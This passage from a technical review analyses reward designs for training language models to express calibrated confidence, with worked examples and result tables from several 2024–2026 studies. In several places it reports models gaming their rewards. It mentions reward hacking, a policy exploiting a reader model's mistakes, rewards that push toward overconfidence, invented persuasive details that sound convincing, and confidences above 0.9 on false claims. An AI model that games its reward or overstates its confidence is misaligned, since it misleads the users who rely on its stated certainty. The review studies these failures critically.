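The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how much the groups differ in their share of true claims, and it lowers the score. The third depends only on how many claims are true, so a forecaster can't change it once the claims are fixed.

The table below gives the terms for the ten claims used earlier to calculate the ECE, six of which are true. The last row gives the terms when every stated confidence is halved.

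| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | m(1 − m) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.026 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.176 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| The model, confidences halved | 0.119 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.269 |

The constant forecaster gains 0.026 from perfect calibration but loses 0.090 because it gives every claim the same confidence. Halving the confidences didn't change the AUROC, but it makes the Brier score worse than the constant forecaster's. With only ten claims, some of the measured resolution is bound to be luck, since small groups differ in their share of true claims even when confidence is unrelated to truth.

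The same comparison doesn't depend on luck in the Ödmark biography, because each claim's chance of being true is known. Stating those chances, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, gives an expected Brier score of 0.163 per claim. A blanket hedge that gives every claim the average chance, 0.57, has a worse expected score of 0.246. The difference of 0.082 is the variance of the three chances, so a blanket hedge worsens the score more when an answer's claims differ more in how likely they are to be true, and not at all when they are equally likely.

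### The choice of claim

All of these results take the claim as given, but a model writing a biography also chooses which claims to make. Even when the model states its confidence honestly, a claim with probability p of being true has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the birthplace and 0.24 for the doctorate. If the model writes that Ödmark took her doctorate "in the 1920s" instead of "in 1924", the probability that the claim is true rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the expected score improves from 0.24 to 0.09. The model is no better at judging its own knowledge, and the reader learns less about the chemist.

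The model also chooses how many claims to make. If the reward is minus the sum of the Brier scores, adding a claim can never raise it, so an empty biography gets the highest possible total. A biography of claims the model knows to be false, each with a stated confidence of 0, gets the same total. Under 2qv − q² instead, a claim whose stated confidence is honest adds p² to the expected reward, which is never negative, so the model gains by including the medal and any number of claims like it.

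If the rule subtracts 0.25 points for every claim, only claims with a chance above 0.5 of being true are worth making. The best confidence to state is still p, because a fixed deduction doesn't depend on q. The rule is proper with or without the deduction, but the deduction changes which claims are worth including in a biography.

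## How can an answer be scored by what a reader predicts from it?

Before a scoring rule can grade a paragraph, someone has to split it into claims and turn its hedges into numbers. Band and colleagues avoid both steps by scoring a reader's predictions instead of the text. They give a reader the paragraph, ask a question about its subject, and score the probabilities the reader assigns to the possible answers.

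Suppose the biography gives a 60% chance that Karin Ödmark received her doctorate in 1924. A reader who is asked for the year and has no other information will assign 1924 a probability of 0.6. A proper scoring rule applies directly to that probability, and the score becomes the reward for the model that wrote the biography.

### Calibration for a particular reader

In Band and colleagues' set-up, the model writes a text z in response to a user's open prompt, and the user later faces a related question x. A function f represents the reader. It takes x and z and returns a forecast f(x, z), which gives a probability for each possible answer. The model is "linguistically calibrated" for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

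This leaves open which kind of calibration the forecasts should have. The strictest kind, distribution calibration, applies to the reader's full set of probabilities. Across all cases where the reader gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, those answers should be right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Confidence calibration is weaker and applies only to the reader's top answer. Of the top answers given a probability of 0.6, 60% should be right. The experiments measure confidence calibration.

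This definition of calibration depends on the reader, so the same text can be calibrated for one person and not for another. If one reader takes "I believe she was born in Uppsala" to mean a probability of 0.9 and another takes it as certain, at most one of them has the right probability.

Forecasts matter because people use them to make decisions, a link that Band and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues. For example, a museum editor who writes labels about chemists might lose 1 point for printing a wrong fact, 0.3 for leaving a fact out, and nothing for printing a right one. If her forecast for 1924 is 0.6, printing the year has an expected loss of 0.4, which is more than 0.3, so she should leave it out.

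If her forecasts are confidence calibrated, she has two guarantees for decisions of this kind. Her average loss from following the forecasts in this way is no higher than it would be with a cut-off suited to a different penalty for omissions. She can also work out her average loss in advance, because 40% of the facts she rates at 0.6 will be wrong. Distribution calibration extends both guarantees to decisions with any other pattern of losses.

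These guarantees cover only how to use a forecast, not how informative it is. Suppose the three facts about Ödmark are open questions whose most likely answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. An editor who knows these probabilities prints only the birthplace, and her average loss is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.23. An editor who knows only their average, 0.57, prints nothing and has a loss of 0.3 on each fact. Over many such biographies, both editors are calibrated and both guarantees hold, but the second editor's average loss is higher.

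### From a trivia question to a hedged paragraph

Training on the results of real decisions would require tracking what users did after reading an answer, so Band and colleagues use trivia instead. They take questions with known short answers from TriviaQA, a public dataset, and have Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, turn each one into an open-ended prompt. One prompt is a request for a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel on a ship. The right answer is *Treasure Island*.

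The policy is Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows some of the time, so the policy must first learn to hedge. Band and colleagues call this stage summary distillation. For each of 10,000 prompts, Llama writes eight separate paragraphs. Claude then merges them into one, giving each claim a confidence that reflects how many of the eight contained it. If six name *Treasure Island*, the summary might give it 75%. Finally, the researchers fine-tune Llama on the prompts and summaries so that it learns to write the hedged paragraph directly.

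At this stage the confidences measure only how often Llama repeats a claim, because nothing has checked the claims against the truth. If Llama makes the same mistake in all eight paragraphs, the summary will state it as a certainty, and Llama will learn to do the same. The reinforcement learning that follows checks only the one claim that answers the trivia question.

### The reader and the reward

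Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every paragraph the policy writes. Band and colleagues ran 1,500 steps with batches of 512, which is too many paragraphs to send to people, or even to Claude at reasonable cost. They therefore trained a cheaper reader to imitate Claude. To create the training data, they had Claude read paragraphs that the fine-tuned policy wrote for a separate pool of 20,000 questions and make forecasts using only the text.

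The low-compute reader has two parts because the right answer could be any string, and no model can output a probability for every possible string. The first part is a 3-billion-parameter model that receives the question and the paragraph and lists every answer in the paragraph. The second is a copy of the fine-tuned policy, trained further to assign a probability to each listed answer, one at a time. Any answer that isn't on the list gets a probability of zero.

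Rating answers one at a time creates a loophole, since nothing makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a paragraph led the reader to put 1.0 on each of five books, the log score would be perfect whichever of them was right. The reward therefore includes a penalty:

R = ln f(right answer) − λ × |1 − sum of the reader's probabilities| + C

Band and colleagues prove that the rule is strictly proper whenever λ is above 1. Multiplying a forecast that adds up to 1 by a factor Z greater than 1 raises the log score by ln Z and the penalty by λ(Z − 1). Since ln Z is smaller than Z − 1, inflating the forecast lowers the total score. They set both λ and the constant C to 5, and report that C reduced reward hacking, meaning ways of raising the reward without doing the task better. A constant doesn't change which paragraph is best, so C presumably helps through the details of the training algorithm. To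 keep the log score finite, they raise any probability below 0.0001 for the right answer to 0.0001.

The trained model's paragraph on the apple barrel gives a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *Tom Sawyer* and 5% to "another book". Suppose the reader lists the three titles with exactly those probabilities. They add up to 0.95, so the penalty is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the reward is ln 0.75 − 0.25 + 5 = 4.46. Other cases work the same way:

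| Paragraph | Right answer's probability | Log score | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written, answer is *Treasure Island* | 0.75 | −0.29 | 0.25 | 4.46 |
| As written, if the answer were *Tom Sawyer* | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Certain and right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Certain and wrong | 0, raised to 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0 | −4.21 |
| Names no book | 0, raised to 0.0001 | −9.21 | 5.00 | −9.21 |

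A paragraph gets the highest reward when it states the right answer with certainty, so a model with access to all the correct answers would never hedge. Hedging can increase the expected reward only because the model has to write without that access.

This formula scores declining to name a book worse than naming a wrong one with complete certainty. A penalty scheme in which "I don't know" is the safe choice would reverse that order. Band and colleagues object to abstaining because it leaves the user with no candidates to consider, and their reward reflects that view.

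It also creates a problem that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose the policy's chances are 0.6 for *Treasure Island*, 0.1 for *Tom Sawyer* and 0.3 for some book it can't name. If the paragraph honestly reserves 30% for "another book", that share adds nothing to the reward even when the answer is another book, and if the reader leaves it off the list, it adds 1.5 to the penalty. The policy does best to divide everything between the two titles it can name, at 86% and 14%. The proof assumes that the reader can put probability on every possible answer, which a paragraph that names only two books doesn't allow. So the reward encourages overconfidence when the policy can't name all the likely answers. Some of the published sample paragraphs leave no probability for unnamed answers. One gives 70% to the gene HEXA and 30% to GAA, and another splits 70, 20 and 10 between three terms. A few samples aren't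 enough to show that the reward caused this, though.

The last component is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the policy's current probability of writing the paragraph divided by its probability before reinforcement learning. A paragraph that has become 22,000 times as likely loses about 1 point. The penalty keeps the policy's text close to the kind that the low-compute reader learned to read, and makes it harder for the policy to find odd wordings that the reader misjudges.

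### Results for Llama 2 7B

Band and colleagues compared the result with a "factuality" model, which started from the same Llama and trained on the same pool of questions, with a reward for giving the right answer and none for expressing confidence. The tests were held-out TriviaQA questions, questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, science exam questions (SciQ), biomedical questions written by experts (BioASQ), and biographies of 500 people. Claude acted as the reader except in one row. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

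| Test | Factuality model | Hedging, fine-tuned only | Hedging, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
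| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The large gap in ECE between the first and last columns is mostly because the model in the last column hedges and the one in the first doesn't. In the tests with Claude as the reader, every answer from the factuality model counts as 100% confident, so its ECE equals its error rate. Comparing the last two columns is more informative because both models hedge. Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE in every row, by about a third on TriviaQA and about an eighth on BioASQ. On BioASQ it hardly changed accuracy, and the model remained badly calibrated.

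A forecaster that assigned 0.65 to every top answer would do even better on TriviaQA, with an ECE of almost zero. Band and colleagues are aware of this and plot accuracy against confidence, which shows that the model uses a wide range of confidences and that accuracy rises with confidence. They don't report an AUROC or a Brier score, so it is hard to tell how much the training improved discrimination. They also don't report the log score they trained on, because readers sometimes assign zero probability to the right answer, which makes the score infinite.

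Much of the TriviaQA result is achievable without reinforcement learning. When Band and colleagues had Llama write eight paragraphs for each test prompt and gave Claude's summary of them directly to the reader, accuracy was 63.7% and the ECE was 0.112. Outside TriviaQA, the trained model did better than these summaries, with an ECE of 0.213 against 0.295 on SciQ, and it needs only one paragraph per prompt. GPT-4, a much stronger model, was given eight example summaries in its prompt and reached 80.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.119 on a sample of TriviaQA questions.

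The biography test is the only one that checks every claim. Claude split each biography into claims, dropped the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It read percentages directly and converted verbal hedges using a table of phrases. The policy had never trained on biographies, so we would expect some loss of calibration, but 0.266 is much worse than 0.108.

The results with human readers are close to those with Claude, but the study's design made agreement likely. Band and colleagues screened 117 crowdworkers with unambiguous examples and kept 15. They later dropped five whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply, and discarded their labels. They told the workers to read the paragraphs literally and showed them the right answer along with the question and paragraph, since the workers had to report whether their top answer was correct as well as how probable the paragraph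 made it. The study therefore tests how careful people interpret a hedged paragraph, and a user who doesn't know the answer might make a different forecast.

Even after this selection, the correlation between human and Claude confidences on the trained model's paragraphs was 0.63, compared with 0.89 between pairs of people on a 5% sample. For the factuality model, whose unhedged answers everyone reads as certain, the correlation between people and Claude was 0.99. People and Claude therefore disagree where there are hedges to interpret.

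Llama 2 7B was a small model even in 2024, so its ECE is a poor guide to current systems. Several later methods don't use a reader. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies a proper scoring rule to the confidence that the model states in its own answer, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) writes this reward as correctness minus the scoring-rule loss. Zhang and colleagues do something similar for each sentence of a long answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B first for calibration and then for factuality, and reports that accuracy on one test of long answers rose from 78.1% to 82.5% and then to 84.4%.

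Other work also uses a forecaster or a reader, but for a different purpose. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) trains the forecaster so that users get calibrated probabilities alongside answers based on retrieved documents. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) scores science news by how much a simulated reader learns from it.

### Claims that no question covers

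In Ödmark's biography, a question about the doctorate leaves the birthplace and the medal unscored. The policy could state the medal as a certainty and get the same reward, apart from the KL penalty. Under the definition, the user gets the question some time after reading the text, so the model has no way to predict which claim will matter. But in training, the prompt is a reworded version of the question, so it shows that the title of the book counts and the details of the plot don't.

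One remedy is to draw the question at random after the policy has written its paragraph. Each claim would then count in proportion to how often a question about it comes up. Band and colleagues suggest collecting questions that better represent what users need. This would help in the same way if the prompts no longer revealed the questions.

When a question covers a claim, this design has an advantage over scoring the claims that a model chooses to make, because the model doesn't set the question and so can't make it easier. An empty biography gets the best possible total when the reward is minus the sum of the Brier scores. Under this design it gets the worst possible reward, because the reader can't put any probability on the right answer. Writing "in the 1920s" instead of giving the year also lowers the reward. If the right year is 1924, a reader who spreads 0.9 evenly over the ten years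 puts only 0.09 on it, and the log score falls from −0.51 to −2.41.

That protection covers only what the questions test. Band and colleagues attribute part of the hedging models' higher accuracy on biographies to their tendency to make less precise claims, which no question had penalised. Still, reinforcement learning lowered the ECE on biographies from 0.301 to 0.266, so at least some of what the policy learned about answers to trivia questions carried over to other claims.

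### How far a reader model can stand in for a person

Band and colleagues told both Claude and the crowdworkers to ignore what they already knew. Otherwise, a reader who knew that the book was *Treasure Island* would forecast correctly whatever the paragraph said, and the reward would no longer depend on the policy's confidence. But people normally use what they know when they read. Someone who half remembers the story will combine that memory with the text, and may become overconfident even if the paragraph is perfectly calibrated. The definition allows for any reader, including this one, but the training and the tests leave such readers out.

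It is also doubtful that a language model can follow such an instruction. *KnowledgeGain* compared simulated readers with people who answered questions before and after reading. A model that was simply given the questions was far too accurate and never answered that it didn't know. Telling it to play a particular kind of person had little effect. Adding an explicit "I don't know" option and prompting the model to put its uncertainty into words helped most. Even then, the simulated reader got more questions right before reading than people did, and the study recommends using simulated readers to compare texts, not to replace human readers.

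*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. It trained a model to explain pictures of birds to neural network listeners, and the training also helped people name the species more accurately from the explanations. I wouldn't put much weight on this result, because the test covered only five species and identifying a bird from a description leaves less room for interpretation than judging how sure "I believe" sounds.

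Real readers also do more than form a probability. In a preliminary study for *U-Lens* (2026), participants marked passages in long answers that seemed uncertain. They explained why the passages seemed that way, how they interpreted the uncertainty and what they might do next. The reader model reduces all of this to a number for each answer.

A further risk is that the policy learns to exploit the reader's mistakes. Band and colleagues guard against this with the KL penalty and by choosing, from the five training checkpoints with the highest reward, the one for which Claude's forecasts were best calibrated. The ECE with human readers was close to the ECE with Claude, so there is little sign that the policy exploited Claude's mistakes in this run. However, they note that many of the trained model's confidence statements are percentages, and reading "75%" is mostly copying. There is less evidence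 that a reader model can interpret ordinary hedges without a fixed table, which is the main reason to use one.

### Training against a listener who accepts or rejects

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) give the reader a simpler task. Their "listener" decides only whether to accept an answer, which is similar to a choice people often face in practice. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw the opening of an answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. In every language tested, they relied more on strongly worded openings than on weak or moderate ones.

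To build training data for DPO, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write ten short answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A second copy of the model acted as the listener and gave each answer a probability of acceptance. Answers above the median of 0.66 counted as accepted. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for the highest rank, followed by right answers that it rejected and then wrong answers that it accepted. The training data consisted of pairs of answers to the same question, ranked in this way.

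Stengel-Eskin and colleagues prompted the listener to pretend that it knew nothing about the world and to judge only the phrasing. This failed, and the listener accepted most of the answers when it was the same model as the speaker. They therefore replaced the answer with a placeholder, so that the listener could judge how sure the text sounded without seeing what it claimed. Band and colleagues couldn't do the same, because their reader has to see the answers to list them.

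The training raised the AUROC of the listener's acceptance probabilities from 0.54 to 0.74. Training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.58, so the gain came mainly from including the listener. The trained model also declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 0.8%, even though no training example did so. The original model had correctly answered 33% of the questions that the trained model declined, and 62% of the others. Declining was therefore sensible on the whole, but it lost a fair number of right answers.

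Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then showed answers to five people, leaving out questions whose answers those people already knew. This handles background knowledge better than telling people to ignore it. People accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from the model before training and 17 of 41 after, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. The study is small, but it tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones without seeing the solution.

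Accepting or rejecting an answer gives much less information than a probability. In the human study, accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one earned 1 point, accepting a wrong one lost 1, and rejecting a right one lost 0.5. If an answer has chance p of being right, accepting it earns 2p − 1 points on average and rejecting it earns 1 − 1.5p, so accepting is better when p is above 4/7, or about 0.57. As long as the listener accepts both, the speaker has no reason to make an answer with a 0.95 chance of being right sound surer than one with a 0.6 chance. The log score in Band and colleagues' reward would score them differently. A single verdict on the whole text also wouldn't work for Ödmark's biography, where the listener should accept the birthplace and reject the medal.

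The listener adds sensitivity to tone. People infer confidence not only from percentages but also from details and an authoritative manner, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained model used more of both. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December, gave its confidence as 100% and added "Duh." They worry that users would find this off-putting. The extra details are a bigger concern, because the reward depends on the accuracy of the short answer but not of the details. A right answer supported by an invented anecdote gets full credit if the anecdote makes it sound convincing.

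## How can each claim be scored directly?

A reward based on a reader's predictions does not score claims that no question covers. Direct scoring includes them by having the model attach a confidence number to every claim. A checker then labels each claim, and a scoring rule grades the number against the label. Checking takes a lot of work because training produces thousands of answers, each with many claims. Three recent methods handle this differently. In LoVeC the checker rates whole sentences, and in CURE it labels a list of claims that the model writes. A method by Wu and colleagues checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem and has to infer the labels for the other claims.

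### A confidence after every sentence

Zhang and colleagues, who presented LoVeC at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, train a model to end each sentence with a tag from 0 to 10. A second model reads the sentence alongside web pages about its subject and rates its accuracy on the same scale. Divide both numbers by 10, so that c is the stated confidence and f the rating. The reward for an answer with n sentences is

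R = λ × (1/n) × Σ [1 + (f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)) ÷ M]

where λ and M are constants that set the scale. When f is 1 or 0, the expression in round brackets is the ordinary log score.

Suppose the Ödmark biography has one sentence per claim, with tags of 9, 6 and 2, and only the medal claim, tagged 2, is false. The log scores are −0.11, −0.51 and −0.22, which average −0.28. With the constants in the published code (λ = 10, M = 6.91), the reward is 9.6. If the model instead tags all three sentences with a 10, the medal claim scores −13.8, the lowest value the code allows, and the reward drops to 3.3.

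The graded rating changes what a tag means. The score is linear in f, so the best tag is the average rating the model expects. A sentence with one certainly true claim and one certainly false claim should get a 5, and so should a sentence with a single claim that has an even chance of being true. The tag doesn't distinguish these two cases, though a reader would want to know which one applies.

The code also gives each sentence a bonus of up to 1.5 points for accuracy. The bonus doesn't depend on the tag, so it doesn't affect which tag is best. The code then raises each sentence's score to the power of 1.5 to widen the gap between the scores of good and bad tags. Strictly speaking, raising the score to a power makes the reward improper. For a claim that the checker will rate either 10 or 0, the best confidence shifts from 0.9 to about 0.92, or from 0.2 to about 0.18. This does little harm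 here because the scale has only eleven steps, so 9 and 2 are still the best tags.

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on tagged answers so that it learns the format. They then train it further with either GRPO or DPO. In the GRPO version, the model writes several answers to a prompt and the formula scores each one. The DPO version uses two copies of a single answer. The preferred copy is tagged with the checker's ratings, and the rejected copy with other numbers drawn at random. Because the sentences are identical, each pair teaches the model only about the tags.

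These pairs aren't equivalent to a proper scoring rule, though. When the rating is 10, a rejected 9 counts as much as a rejected 0. With unlimited data, DPO would lead the model to choose the most likely rating. It would give a 10 to a sentence with a 0.6 chance of a 10 and a 0.4 chance of a 0, although a 6 would get the best expected log score. Supervised fine-tuning on the same ratings has the same flaw.

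The main experiments train Llama 3 8B on part of WildHallu, a set of 7,919 subjects from people's conversations with chatbots. They test it on another part of WildHallu, on 183 biographies (Bios), and on a set of questions about people, cities, films and companies (PopQA). In "free-form tagging", the model writes an answer and tags it as it goes. In "iterative tagging", it tags a fixed text that the original Llama wrote. Using a fixed text makes the comparison fairer, because a model that writes its own sentences could improve its results by writing easier ones.

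The strongest earlier method, LUQ, has the model answer several times and measures how much the answers agree. Each cell below gives the ECE, adapted to graded ratings, followed by the rank correlation between the confidences and the ratings. The correlation is 1 if both put the sentences in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Method | WildHallu | Bios | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
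| Llama, only prompted for tags | 0.060, 0.091 | 0.241, 0.012 | 0.237, 0.049 |
| LUQ | 0.215, 0.568 | 0.295, 0.638 | 0.232, 0.625 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, fixed text | 0.152, 0.511 | 0.258, 0.560 | 0.259, 0.527 |
| GRPO, fixed text | 0.025, 0.570 | 0.042, 0.647 | 0.062, 0.628 |
| DPO, fixed text | 0.050, 0.604 | 0.073, 0.656 | 0.017, 0.631 |
| GRPO, free-form | 0.082, 0.631 | 0.111, 0.687 | 0.051, 0.630 |
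| DPO, free-form | 0.054, 0.621 | 0.061, 0.674 | 0.040, 0.626 |

On WildHallu, the prompted Llama behaves much like a forecaster that gives every sentence the same confidence. Its ECE is low, but it has almost no ability to rank its sentences by how likely they are to be correct. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to rank them but leaves its confidence too high. Reinforcement learning corrects the overconfidence and improves the ranking somewhat. DPO does about as well as GRPO, so the theoretical flaw in DPO's preference pairs seems to matter less in practice than expected.

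LUQ orders sentences almost as well as the trained models do. It does worse mainly on ECE, which is unsurprising because its scores measure agreement between answers and weren't designed as probabilities of truth. Rescaling those scores on a few hundred labelled sentences might remove much of the difference, but the comparison doesn't test this. LoVeC's advantage in speed is clearer, since it needs only one answer and ran about 20 times faster than LUQ on the WildHallu test. Averaging the two methods' scores raised the rank correlation by about 5 points but sometimes made calibration worse. On Bios, the ECE rose from 0.061 to 0.180.

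The gains are also less consistent on a second model, Gemma 2 9B. For fixed PopQA text, the ECE was lower after DPO (0.132) than with LUQ (0.151), but higher after GRPO (0.181).

Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on the squared and the absolute difference between tag and rating. On fixed WildHallu text, the ECE was 0.025 with the log reward, 0.087 with the squared difference and 0.108 with the absolute difference. They attribute the log reward's success to its being a proper scoring rule and to its sharp penalty for overconfident errors. The squared difference is also a proper scoring rule, so of these two reasons, only the penalty can explain why the log reward did better. The absolute difference rewards exaggerated tags when claims are rated only true or false. With graded ratings, the tag that earns the most reward is the median rating, which may be why the absolute difference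 harmed calibration so little.

In another test, the model tagged each sentence without seeing the tags it had given earlier ones. The rank correlation after GRPO fell from 0.570 to 0.430. Apparently the model chooses each tag partly by comparison with its earlier tags.

Claims can carry a simple flag instead of a number. *LoGU* (2024) uses supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO to train models to mark uncertain claims in the wording of a long answer. It addresses two faults, which it calls uncertainty suppression and uncertainty misalignment, and reports fewer false claims and more precise flags without a loss of coverage. Because it treats uncertainty as binary, the medal at 0.2 and another claim at 0.45 would get the same flag. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark covering long and short answers, tests whether models can express uncertainty this selectively when simply prompted to do so about anything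 they are unsure of. Zhang and colleagues left LoGU and the reader-based method of Band and colleagues out of their comparison because worded uncertainty is hard to score automatically, so we can't tell from their results whether numbers or words work better.

### A list of claims, trained in stages

A sentence tag can't show which half of a sentence is doubtful. CURE, which Liu and Wang describe in *Think Through Uncertainty*, scores each claim separately. The model first reasons about the question, noting its confidence in each fact and the reason for it. It then lists self-contained claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. When someone uses the model, a filter drops every claim below 0.8, and the model is prompted to turn the rest into prose with their confidences attached. Of the three claims about Ödmark, only the one about her birthplace would remain.

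Training has three stages. The first uses 2,987 examples to teach Llama 3.1 8B the format. Next, a checking program compares each claim with search results, and a larger Llama corrects the claim's stated confidence to above 0.8 if it is supported, about 0.5 if the results are inconclusive, and near 0 if it is unsupported. Finally, GRPO rewards the model for claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning.

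The second stage trains calibration with DPO. For each prompt, the model writes four outputs, and the one with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected example. To produce the preferred example, the larger Llama corrects the confidences in that output as before and leaves the claims unchanged.

The third stage returns to GRPO, with a reward that counts true claims and subtracts a fixed amount for each claim. This reward applies only to the words of the claims, so it can't directly train the model to state higher confidences.

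The results after each stage, as accuracy and then AUROC, are:

| Test | After stage 1 | After calibration | After factuality training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 78.1%, 0.605 | 82.5%, 0.648 | 84.4%, 0.667 |
| LongFact | 83.7%, 0.598 | 89.8%, 0.656 | 90.2%, 0.669 |
| Biography | 49.2%, 0.618 | 64.7%, 0.688 | 65.9%, 0.676 |

Accuracy rises most in the calibration stage, even though the two examples in each pair make the same claims. Liu and Wang conclude that learning about its own uncertainty helps the model state more facts correctly. The filter may explain the rise more simply. If the model gives more of its false claims a confidence below 0.8, fewer of them reach the reader, even if the model's factual knowledge has not improved.

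CURE's results were weakest on biographies, where it raised accuracy from the original Llama's 45.7% to 65.9% but worsened the ECE from 0.124 to 0.189 and the AUROC from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang explain that the original model was usually wrong and gave everything low confidence, so its confidence happened to match its accuracy. That could explain the change in ECE but not in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence. The original model's confidence was also calculated from its word probabilities, whereas CURE's was stated in its answers.

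### Why a joint reward failed

It would be simpler to reward truth and calibration together. Liu and Wang tried this with a reward in which each claim earns

v + [1 − (v − q)²] − cost

where v is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and q is the stated confidence. For any given claim, the best value of q is still the chance that it is true. Yet about 95% of the confidences that the trained model stated were above 0.9, whether the claims were true or not.

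Their first explanation is that training makes more of the claims true, so a model that is confident about everything is penalized less often. The second is that GRPO compares whole answers, and different answers to the same prompt make different claims.

The Ödmark biography shows how this can outweigh the reward for stating confidence honestly. Suppose the model gives all three claims a confidence of 0.95. Changing these to the honest 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 would raise the expected reward by 0.69 points. But a single claim at 0.95 adds 1.9 points more if it is true than if it is false. So the highest reward in the group will usually go to whichever biography happens to have more true claims, even if its stated confidences are far off.

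GRPO then reinforces the whole winning answer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when the only reward comes at the end, GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer the same credit. If the winning biography falsely says that its subject won a medal and gives that claim 0.95 confidence, training makes that 0.95 more likely along with the rest of the answer.

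To test these explanations, Liu and Wang started from the end of stage 1 and compared several ways of continuing. The results are for FactBench:

| Training after stage 1 | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, 4 answers per prompt | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| Joint reward, 8 answers | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.612 |
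| Joint reward, 16 answers | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Joint reward, 16 answers, false claims weighted up | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Calibration only, GRPO | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| Calibration only, DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO, then factuality (CURE) | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

The joint reward worsened ECE with 4 or 8 answers per prompt and improved it with 16. DPO worsened it slightly. The best joint version is within half a percentage point of CURE on accuracy and within 0.007 on ECE, and it has a better Brier score. The main evidence for separate stages is therefore CURE's higher AUROC, 0.667 against 0.621.

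Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC because, they argue, a model can do well on ECE and Brier by always predicting the average. That is true of ECE, but the Brier score also rewards discrimination. In these results, the penalty for miscalibration is larger than that reward. A forecaster who knew CURE's accuracy and gave every claim a confidence of 0.844 would have a Brier score of 0.132, well below CURE's 0.195 (lower is better). Every other row in the table also has a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of its own accuracy would.

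Part of the problem may be how the DPO pairs are made. Suppose the model gives Ödmark's doctorate a confidence of 0.6, which reflects its actual uncertainty, and the larger Llama treats this as a mismatch. The corrected number will be above 0.8 if the claim is true and near 0 if it is false, so training favours the corrected number over 0.6 either way. This pushes confidences towards the extremes, which would fit DPO's results: the AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.648, but the Brier score worsened from 0.200 to 0.214.

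LoVeC's results suggest that GRPO can teach calibration. LoVeC also gives one reward to a whole answer, yet its ECE on WildHallu fell from 0.152 to 0.025. A likely reason is that its reward gives very little weight to truth, so differences in content interfere less. When CURE used GRPO for calibration alone, ECE also fell, though AUROC did not improve. I read the joint-training result more as evidence of a problem with combining truth and calibration in one reward than as evidence against GRPO.

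Work on short answers and reasoning problems supports the same conclusion. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), RLCR, which adds a Brier term to the reward for a correct answer, did worse than plain GRPO on both accuracy and ECE. That paper's own method rewards a margin in confidence instead. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes ReDoubt, which separates correctness and calibration as CURE does but in the opposite order, training for correct answers first and then applying a log score to the confidence.

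### Steps with only the final answer checked

LoVeC and CURE both need a label for every unit they score. In mathematics, a program can easily check a final answer, but checking each step of a solution is much harder. Wu and colleagues train a model to state a confidence for every step while using only the label for the final answer.

Wu and colleagues turned to stated confidence after their first model largely failed to follow the thresholds in its prompts. Wrong answers became rarer over the 60 training steps, but the ratio of right to wrong answers was no better at strict thresholds than at lenient ones. The model even gave some wrong answers when the prompt required certainty. They think that sampling a new threshold for each prompt made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026)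 has since returned to explicit targets, so this small experiment shouldn't settle whether they can work.
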